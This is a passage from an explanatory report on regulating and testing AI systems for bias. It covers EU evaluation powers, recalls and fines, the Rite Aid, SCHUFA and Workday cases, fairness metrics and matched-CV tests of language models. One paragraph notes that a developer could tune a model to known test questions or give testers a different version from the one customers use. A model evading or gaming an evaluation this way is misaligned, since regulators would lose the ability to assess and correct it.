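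*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access to an AI model the European Commission can demand. In the least intrusive form, testers send the model questions through the same kind of interface that customers use and study its answers. The Commission can also ask for the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Testers may inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running, and can have as much access as the company's own employees, or more.

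Access to a model's weights could help an authority find bias. Testers with an ordinary interface can submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the answers. With the weights, they can also try to find out which internal features produce the difference, and whether changing those features removes it. They can also run far more tests, because the company cannot limit the number of questions.

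A developer that knew the test questions could adjust the model to do well on them. The Commission can therefore require the developer to switch off any logs that would record the testers' work. The developer also may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. It could still supply a version of the model that differs from the one its customers use, so testers would need to compare the two.

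These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They are more useful for investigating dangerous capabilities than everyday bias. The basic duties for general-purpose models concern documentation and copyright, so checking compliance with them does not involve testing whether a model treats men and women equally. For the most advanced models, the Office could examine discrimination as a threat to fundamental rights, but it would have to show that the risk is large enough to count as systemic. Bias in a particular hiring tool is easier to tackle under the rules for high-risk systems, once they apply.

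### Corrections, recalls and fines

When a national authority finds that a high-risk system breaks the rules, the authority can order the developer to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. Article 79 gives the developer at most 15 working days if the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To correct bias, the developer might retrain the model, remove an input or restrict the system to uses where it works well. The developer may claim success after fixing only the cases that the authority cited, so the authority has to test the new version on other cases.

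Some violations are much easier to prove because the authority does not have to show that the system is biased or has harmed anyone. Under *Article 83, EU AI Act*, an authority can restrict or recall a high-risk system if the developer has failed to register it, declare that it complies or provide technical documentation, and does not correct this when told to. A developer that meets these requirements can avoid these measures even if its system is biased.

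The European Commission can make similar demands about general-purpose models. *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the matter is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens a case. For this it needs only initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

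How well a recall works depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone in the EU. If it published the weights for download, it can remove the official copy but cannot delete the copies others have made. A bank that has built a credit tool on one of those copies could keep using the tool unless a national authority acted against it.

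The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose fines up to the same maximum for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information.

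The Commission must send such a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, though the Commission may withhold some documents. These protections help prevent mistakes, but they also give a company with a large legal team many chances to object. The company can appeal any fine to the EU's courts.

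A developer can sometimes end a case early by offering commitments. For AI systems, the AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case without finding a violation. The affected people may then get a working correction years sooner than they would after a court case. But the developer may promise something easy to carry out, such as a new internal policy, that does little to reduce the bias. The Office must reject commitments that cannot ensure compliance, and it must publish those it accepts. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

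None of these penalties automatically compensates the people a biased system turned down. The AI Office's fines on AI systems go into the EU budget, and a rejected applicant who wants damages has to bring a separate claim.

### Rite Aid and enforcement under general law

An authority can also act without a law specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can pursue "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. In December 2023 it announced a case against Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters and alerted employees when it found a match.

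According to the FTC's complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had put poor-quality photos in the database, had trained employees badly and had not tracked how often the alerts were wrong.

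Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the photos and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell other companies that had received the photos to do the same. If it later used another biometric security system, it would have to test it for accuracy and bias, monitor it, tell people when it added them to a database, and investigate their complaints. It would also have to stop using it if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme it had ended more than three years earlier.

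The FTC did not need a register, a conformity assessment or a list of high-risk uses to bring this case. Its order went further than many fines would have, because it took away both the technology and whatever Rite Aid had built with the data. But it came more than three years after the company stopped using the software, too late to protect the customers whom employees had wrongly accused. The order bound only Rite Aid, the deployer, not the outside companies that supplied the technology. It also had little time to work, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

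The FTC continued to use settlement orders in AI cases through 2025, but mostly for narrower purposes. In January 2025 it finalised an order that stops IntelliVision, a developer of facial recognition software, from claiming without evidence that its product is free of racial and gender bias. Later that year, under new leadership, it made a similar order about accuracy claims for a tool that detects AI-written text. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on innovation. The FTC still has the legal power it used against Rite Aid, but since that case it has seemed more willing to punish false advertising than to ban a harmful use of AI.

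## Who is responsible when the developer and the user are different organisations?

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. An employer buys it, sets the pass mark at 80 and automatically rejects everyone below that. A woman who scores 76 is rejected and complains of sex discrimination. The employer replies that it did not build the tool, and the developer replies that it did not reject anybody. Both replies are true, so courts and lawmakers have had to decide how far either is a defence.

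### What each company knows and controls

The developer chose the training data and the characteristics the tool uses. It knows how the tool performed in its own tests and, if it runs the software for many employers, may hold data on millions of applications. But it usually doesn't know what a particular job requires or how the people who got the job performed. The employer knows more about both. It also decides where to put the pass mark, whether anyone reads the applications below it, and whether to use the tool at all. But it usually can't see how the tool arrives at a score.

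A biased result can depend on both the developer's and the employer's choices. Suppose a hiring tool gives men an average score of 62 and women 58, although the two groups are equally qualified. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a pass mark of 60 lets through about 55% of men and 45% of women. A pass mark of 80 lets through about 12% of men and 7% of women, so a woman's chance of passing falls from roughly four-fifths of a man's to three-fifths. The developer's tool produced the four-point gap, but the employer's higher pass mark made its effect worse. A developer that had tested the tool only at 60 could accurately report a smaller disparity than the one this employer's applicants faced.

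The two companies can also decide by contract who pays. The developer's terms may cap its liability or require the employer to indemnify it (cover its losses) if someone sues. Such terms do not take away the applicant's legal claims. But if the employer bears the whole cost, the developer, which is the only one able to fix the scores, has less financial reason to do so.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions. The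 data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency can be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it calculates a score that a lender then uses. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA, the agency in the case, did this automatically. The score also had to affect the person significantly, and according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. An agency therefore needs one of Article 22's exceptions if a lender "draws strongly" on its score in this way.

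The judges wanted to close a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, because it had not made that decision. The bank would generally be unable to give her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In the later Dun & Bradstreet case, the duty to explain also fell on the credit assessor, not the phone company.

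However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. This makes an agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score may be a decision when a bank rejects everyone below a cut-off, but only a piece of information when staff weigh it against payslips. The agency may not know which a given bank does.

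*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, interprets the ruling as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. The seller of the hiring tool could therefore fall under Article 22 if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. However, a seller that handles applicants' data only on the employer's instructions is normally a "processor", and could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. SCHUFA could not make this argument because it was a "controller", a company that decides for itself why and how to use personal data.

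### Mobley v. Workday

The main US case concerns discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work, defines an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. The laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. Mobley argues that Workday is directly liable as an agent because companies handed it part of their hiring. His surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

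Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024. That July she let much of an amended version proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because software that recommends some candidates and rejects others takes part in the decision and does more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

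Control is a weak point in the theory. An agent normally acts under the control of the organisation it works for, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run. Workday could therefore call itself an independent contractor. Chang answers that what matters is the right to control, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. On Chang's account, a supplier that only stores applications in a database would not be an agent. The tool in the example probably would be, because it determined who reached the pass mark the employer chose.

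In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim by applicants aged 40 or over. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, although many people would have sent more than one. In January 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. Workday also said that the California decision supporting such claims had relied on deference to a federal agency's reading of the law, a practice the Supreme Court has since ended. Lin replied that the decision did not depend on deference, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal early.

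In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to people outside the state who seek jobs outside it, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

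No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings on dismissal only establish that Mobley would have a case if the allegations were true, and a higher court could still reject the agency theory. The lawsuit matters more because federal agencies have reduced their role in enforcement. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April an executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for agencies. Neither step changed Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

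### When a deployer becomes a developer under the AI Act

The AI Act avoids some of this uncertainty by giving developers and deployers separate duties. For hiring tools, these duties start in December 2027. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

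An employer that moves the tool's pass mark within the range the developer planned for remains a deployer. If the employer retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, and the developer had not planned for that, the employer probably becomes the developer. It then has to do the risk assessment, testing and documentation itself.

An employer can also become a developer without changing any code, by giving an existing system a high-risk purpose. Using a general chatbot to rank CVs probably does this. The original developer must then normally cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A developer that includes this restriction in its terms can therefore leave the employer with duties it lacks the information to fulfil.

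### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 and postponed its start in 2025. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. The new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

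The change reduced developers' duties. As Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains, the 2024 law would have made developers summarise their training data for deployers and report known discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. The replacement drops these requirements and imposes less extensive duties, on matters such as a tool's intended uses and limitations. If a developer finds a gap between men's and women's scores, the employer using the tool might therefore not hear about it.

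ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that deployers, by contrast, must describe an adverse decision and the tool's role in it to the person affected within 30 days. They must also tell the person how to find out more, including the name of the tool's developer, so the rejected woman in the example could at least learn whose software had scored her. She could not sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

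According to Holland & Knight (2026), the new law also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving such tools. A developer could no longer use an indemnity to make the employer pay for discrimination the developer caused. The two companies could still argue at length about whose act caused the gap, particularly when the score and the pass mark both contributed.

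### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. For the first time, this strict liability includes software sold on its own (Wolf Theiss, *Software, digital products and AI*). The directive also makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and, in some situations, lets courts presume that a product was defective. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

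These rules place liability on the developer more firmly than anything else in EU law, but they will not help most people rejected by a biased system. The directive covers physical injury, psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A patient injured after following a medical chatbot's false advice might have a claim, but the woman who lost a job opportunity would not unless the rejection had caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

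The rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Some countries may miss the deadline. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third had published draft laws.

### The British committee's proposals

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. British laws that could cover AI apply mainly once somebody deploys a system, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of its September report. This helps to explain the committee's finding that developers can pass liability on to their customers. Regulators also have no power to test or block a system before its release.

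The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It proposes an AI Bill that would require every organisation in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, depending on its role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them, and a single regulator could penalise companies that broke the rules. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that the committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for defining these duties but does not draft any clauses. A bill would still have to settle how to divide damages when the developer and the user had both been careless.

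In November a second parliamentary committee raised the same problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in British AI safety rules, and suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. But it deals mainly with the most capable models, and less with products such as hiring tools.

The government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November but had not done so by 1 December, when campaigners complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In July 2024 an earlier administration promised to work towards a law for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill had followed by October 2026.

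### The case for holding deployers responsible

Workday's defence is similar to SCHUFA's. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that they look only at job qualifications, and that it tests them to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Employers do control much that a developer cannot. A typing test that excludes people with hand injuries may be reasonable for a court stenographer but not for a gardener, and the employer decides which applicants take it. An employer that could pass every claim back to the developer would also have less reason to check its own results.

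Developers cannot foresee every use either. The company behind a general chatbot may have millions of customers and not know that one of them uses it to rank CVs. If it had to pay for whatever its customers did, it might ban sensitive uses altogether or raise its prices to cover the risk. Small companies would struggle most, and the App Association (2025), a trade group, urged the human rights committee to take account of small developers. Complying with several regimes at once is another burden, and technology companies told the same inquiry that they would welcome more consistent standards worldwide (Computer Weekly, *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*).

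The argument about unforeseeable uses is convincing for a general chatbot but weak for a product sold for hiring. The developer of a hiring product knows employers will set pass marks, so it can test the scores at several pass marks and warn customers where the gap between men and women widens. The claim that the customer decides also depends on what customers do in practice. German banks were formally free to lend to people with low SCHUFA scores, but almost never did.

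It seems fairest to hold developers responsible for faults they could have found in the uses they sell a product for, and deployers responsible for the settings they choose and for results among their own applicants. Proving which organisation was at fault is harder, because each holds only part of the evidence. An authority that questions just one may get only that organisation's evidence and a plausible account of why the other is to blame.

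## How is a system tested for bias?

The simplest test for bias compares how often a system selects people from each group. An employer can do this with its own records, without knowing how the software works. But a system that selects men and women equally often can still make more mistakes about one group than the other. Several reasonable definitions of equal treatment conflict, so whoever tests a system has to choose between them. The tester also needs data about people's sex or ethnicity, which the employer may not have.

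### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67.

In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted a guideline for judging such ratios. Under it, agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The employer then has to justify the selection method, for example by showing that it predicts job performance. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also uses the impact ratio.

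Four-fifths is only a rule of thumb, and the guideline makes exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on small numbers and could easily be due to chance. Testers usually check this by dividing the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. If men and women really had the same chance of selection, the standard error would be

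√[s(1−s) × (1/200 + 1/150)],

where s is the overall selection rate, 90/350. This comes to 4.7 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a hundred.

With a tenth of the applicants, the tool selects 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women. The ratio is still 0.67, but the gap is now only about 0.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about half the time. The sample no longer shows a reliable gap, but it doesn't show that the tool is fair either. In such cases, the guideline allows agencies to look at a longer period, or at results from other places that used the same method in similar circumstances. A developer that runs one tool for hundreds of employers may be the only organisation with enough applicants to determine whether the gap is due to chance.

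In a large sample, a tool can pass the four-fifths test and still have a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it selects 30% of 2,000 men and 25% of 1,500 women, the ratio is 0.83 but the gap is 3.3 standard errors. Under the guideline, such a gap can still be adverse impact if it also matters in practice.

Totals can also hide gaps. Suppose 100 White men, 100 White women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and a tool selects 40 of the White men, 20 of the White women, 20 of the Black men and 40 of the Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 30%, and so do Black and White applicants, but White women and Black men are selected at half the rate of White men and Black women. A tool that disadvantages women can also go unnoticed if managers favour women at the interview stage. Under the guideline, agencies normally do not examine the separate stages if the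 whole process shows no adverse impact, so someone testing the tool has to examine the results of the stage where it is used.

### The United States drops the guideline

The EEOC has approved a final rule rescinding the guideline, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report by SHRM, an association of HR professionals. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* dates the 2–1 vote to 8 December 2026 and notes that the law on disparate impact remains. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the change was due to take effect in January 2027 and, according to the EEOC, would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

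The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent. The department argues that this pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid unequal results. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

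The opinion would count a gap only if it points to likely intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection methods are related to the job. But the Supreme Court held in 1971 that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse a practice that acts as a "built-in headwind" against one group, and Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991. The opinion does not bind the courts. Its approach would be particularly hard to apply to software. A model that has learned to mark women down has no intentions, so a claimant would have to find evidence of discriminatory intent in the people who built or bought it.

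### How equal selection rates hide unequal errors

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 100 in each group are qualified. A tool selects 50 men, 45 of them qualified, and 50 women, 25 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1 because the selection rates are equal. But the tool has chosen well among the men and no better than chance among the women, so it rejects 75 qualified women and 55 qualified men.

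Three measures show such differences. In these measures, "positive" means whatever the system is looking for, such as a good candidate or a likely fraudster.

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the characteristic whom the system wrongly flags. In the example it is 5% for men (5 of 100) and 25% for women (25 of 100).
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the characteristic whom the system misses, here 55% for men and 75% for women.
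- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who really have the characteristic, here 90% for men and 50% for women.

All three require the tester to know who was really qualified. Employers rarely know this about the people they turned down, which is one practical reason selection rates are popular.

### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica analysed people scored by COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk, which means their FPR was higher. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, which means their PPVs were equal.

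Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be right. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with equal PPVs must have unequal FPRs, unequal FNRs or both. Let p be the share of a group that really reoffends. Then the share of the group that the tool rightly flags is p × (1−FNR), and the share it wrongly flags is (1−p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Putting these together gives

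FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different p, their FPRs must differ. The table shows the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 210 | 350 |
| Others rated high-risk | 90 | 150 |
| PPV | 210/300 = 70% | 350/500 = 70% |
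| FNR | 90/300 = 30% | 150/500 = 30% |
| FPR | 90/700 ≈ 13% | 150/500 = 30% |

Someone in group B who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as a similar person in group A. To lower group B's false positive rate to 13% while still catching 350 reoffenders, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about 64 people. A high-risk rating would then be right roughly 85% of the time in group B but 70% in group A, so a judge would have reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's group. The tool could instead match group A's positive predictive value and false positive rate by catching only 150 of group B's 500 reoffenders, but its false negative rate for group B would be 70%. The conflict disappears if both groups have the same true rate of reoffending, or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, which few real systems achieve.

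In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at a higher cut-off for "high-risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. If a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, people in group B who would not have reoffended would serve about two months longer on average than their counterparts in group A (12 months × 17 percentage points).

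Testers also need to check the figures they use for each group's true rate of mistakes, because these come from records. In the invented example of the Dutch benefits checks, foreigners seemed to make five times as many mistakes only because the office had checked them more. A tester who trusted those records might accept a higher false positive rate for foreign applicants as mathematically unavoidable when it actually resulted from past bias.

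### Which equality should an authority require?

The choice of measure depends on which mistake does the most harm and who suffers it, so calculation alone can't settle it. For a system that selects families for fraud investigations, the false positive rate is a natural starting point, since a false positive puts an innocent family under suspicion. In hiring, the false negative rate is closer to what applicants care about, which is whether qualified people get a fair chance. Where nobody can say who was qualified, selection rates may be the best available substitute. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

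The AI Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, count five mentions of fairness in its 144 pages and no definition in the binding part. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticize the Act for having no measurable standard of fairness, which they think creates legal risk for developers and could deter investment. They propose a public platform where developers would report several fairness measures each year, with a mark showing whether an outside body had audited the figures.

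Publishing several measures would at least stop a developer from choosing the most flattering one. But it would not tell the developer which gap to close, and an authority must specify that when it orders a correction. If the authority demands equal PPVs across groups and later fines the developer because its FPRs and FNRs are not both equal, the developer can fairly reply that no imperfect tool can meet all three demands when the groups' true rates differ.

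### Testing language models with matched CVs

A system built for one task produces a score or a yes/no answer that a tester can count, but a language model answers in free text, and there may be no list of past decisions to compare. Testers therefore often create matched pairs of cases, such as the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. Researchers have long tested human employers in a similar way, by sending them fictitious applications.

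Matching makes a test more sensitive because the two candidates in each pair are otherwise identical. Suppose a tester runs 500 CVs, each in a male and a female version, and the model recommends an interview for 150 of the men (30%) and 130 of the women (26%). If these were 1,000 unrelated applicants, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. But a matched test counts only the pairs in which the two versions got different answers. If the model recommended only the man in 40 pairs and only the woman in 20, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors.

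The tester still has to rule out other explanations. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the tester needs to run each version several times. A single name can also suggest an age or a social class, so it helps to use many names for each group. If the model ranks several CVs at once, their order may affect the result, so the tester has to shuffle them. Free text is harder to assess. To compare two reference letters, someone must decide what counts as weaker praise, and a second model used to judge this may have its own biases.

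A matched test also misses proxies, because it changes only the name. If a model marks down career breaks, both versions of a CV with a two-year gap lose the same number of points, and the test shows no bias. Among real applicants, more women than men may have such gaps, so the model would select fewer women. An authority therefore also needs to compare the selection rates of real applicants, which would reveal the difference but could not show by itself whether career breaks caused it.

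Laboratory results may also not carry over to a particular employer. The employer writes its own instructions for the model, uses its own job descriptions and may add a cut-off, and the developer may update the model after the test. Applicants also differ in more than their names, for instance in how they write English. A matched test ends with the model's answer, before a manager accepts or rejects it. A developer can run matched tests before release, but somebody has to repeat the check on the finished product and with real applicants.

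### The sensitive data that testers need

Calculating an impact ratio for an ethnic group requires knowing which applicants belong to it. The EU's GDPR treats ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation as sensitive data, which organisations may use only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so a gap between men and women is easier to test for than one between ethnic groups.

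There are good reasons for the restriction, since this information can be used to discriminate, as the Dutch benefits office's searches by nationality show. But it can also be used to prove discrimination. The later finding that the office had checked parents of foreign descent more often depended on knowing where families came from.

Testers can guess ethnicity from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 30% and 20%, and the tester wrongly assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 28% and 22%, and the impact ratio will rise from 0.67 to 0.79, almost enough to pass the four-fifths test. Asking applicants directly is more accurate if most of them answer, but some will fear that the employer will use their answers against them.

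Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception to the restriction. It originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment extends this legal basis to other AI models and systems, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The use must be strictly necessary, and a developer must first consider whether non-sensitive or artificial data would do. The developer must also replace names with codes, control who has access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time.

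The amendment permits these tests but does not require them. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 10 will separately require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and take steps against it. Other developers can choose whether to look, and some may prefer not to, since a test that finds a gap creates a document that an authority or a claimant could later ask for.

The United States is moving the other way. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, on the same day it voted on the guidelines. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had used the figures to favour some groups in hiring, and that the agency can still subpoena data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against,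 said that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would make it harder to prove. Because the reports covered employees rather than applicants, they could not show whether a particular tool was biased. But investigators often used them early on to decide which employers to examine, and a subpoena is little help until they have chosen one.

### The European standard on bias

The AI Act states general duties and leaves the technical detail to standards. A developer that follows an officially recognised ("harmonised") standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is a draft. It comes from a working group on engineering in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

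Work on the text began in November 2024, and the German standards institute DIN issued the draft in November 2026, according to its project page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft covers biased data and bias that comes from an algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias that the developer and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system. Depending on how the final text handles this, companies could have considerable say over which biases count as a problem.

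Drafts at this stage normally go through a public enquiry, where national standards bodies comment and vote, followed by a formal vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and that the committee would deal with comments in the next version. If that happens here, a valid objection to the choice of fairness measure could come too late for the first edition.

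In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) set out the main objection to this arrangement, which is that the Act in effect hands the political and legal question of what counts as unfair to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to decide alone, but it may never finish if it waits for groups with opposing interests to agree. Its text could also be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many uses of AI. Davis and Schmidt note that an existing international specification on unwanted bias avoids the argument over what bias is.

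Participation in standard-setting is also uneven. In slides for a January event, published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), trade union representatives complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies vote, and the unions do not have an expert in each of the 34 member countries. Their formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth", according to the slides. A company that sells hiring tools can pay an employee to attend meetings for two years, but the applicants those tools reject have a representative only if a union or charity funds one.

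Davis and Schmidt say that the decision to rely on standards is easy to criticise, but that a better solution is harder to find. Parliament could hardly have written rules for every use of AI, and standards bodies can update a text faster than lawmakers can amend an act. Standards also give developers legal certainty. The European committee has more guidance than an international one would, because EU law on fundamental rights already settles some of the disputed values. In January 2025 the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection.

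Engineers and statisticians are the right people to decide how to calculate an error rate, how large a sample must be and what a test report should contain. The case for relying on them is much weaker when the choice is between equal error rates and equal positive predictive values, because technical expertise cannot settle whether wrongly suspecting a family matters more than missing a fraud. A standard could require developers to report all the measures and leave that choice to lawmakers or an authority, who would have to defend it in public.

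## Has outside supervision reduced bias?

Outside supervision has reduced one measured form of bias, in how Meta distributes housing advertisements, though advertisers also reached fewer people for their money. The evidence for this reduction is fairly strong. New York City's audit law for hiring tools has led some employers to publish figures, but nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer. Some makers of face-analysis software improved their products after researchers named them publicly, without legal pressure.

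### What would count as evidence

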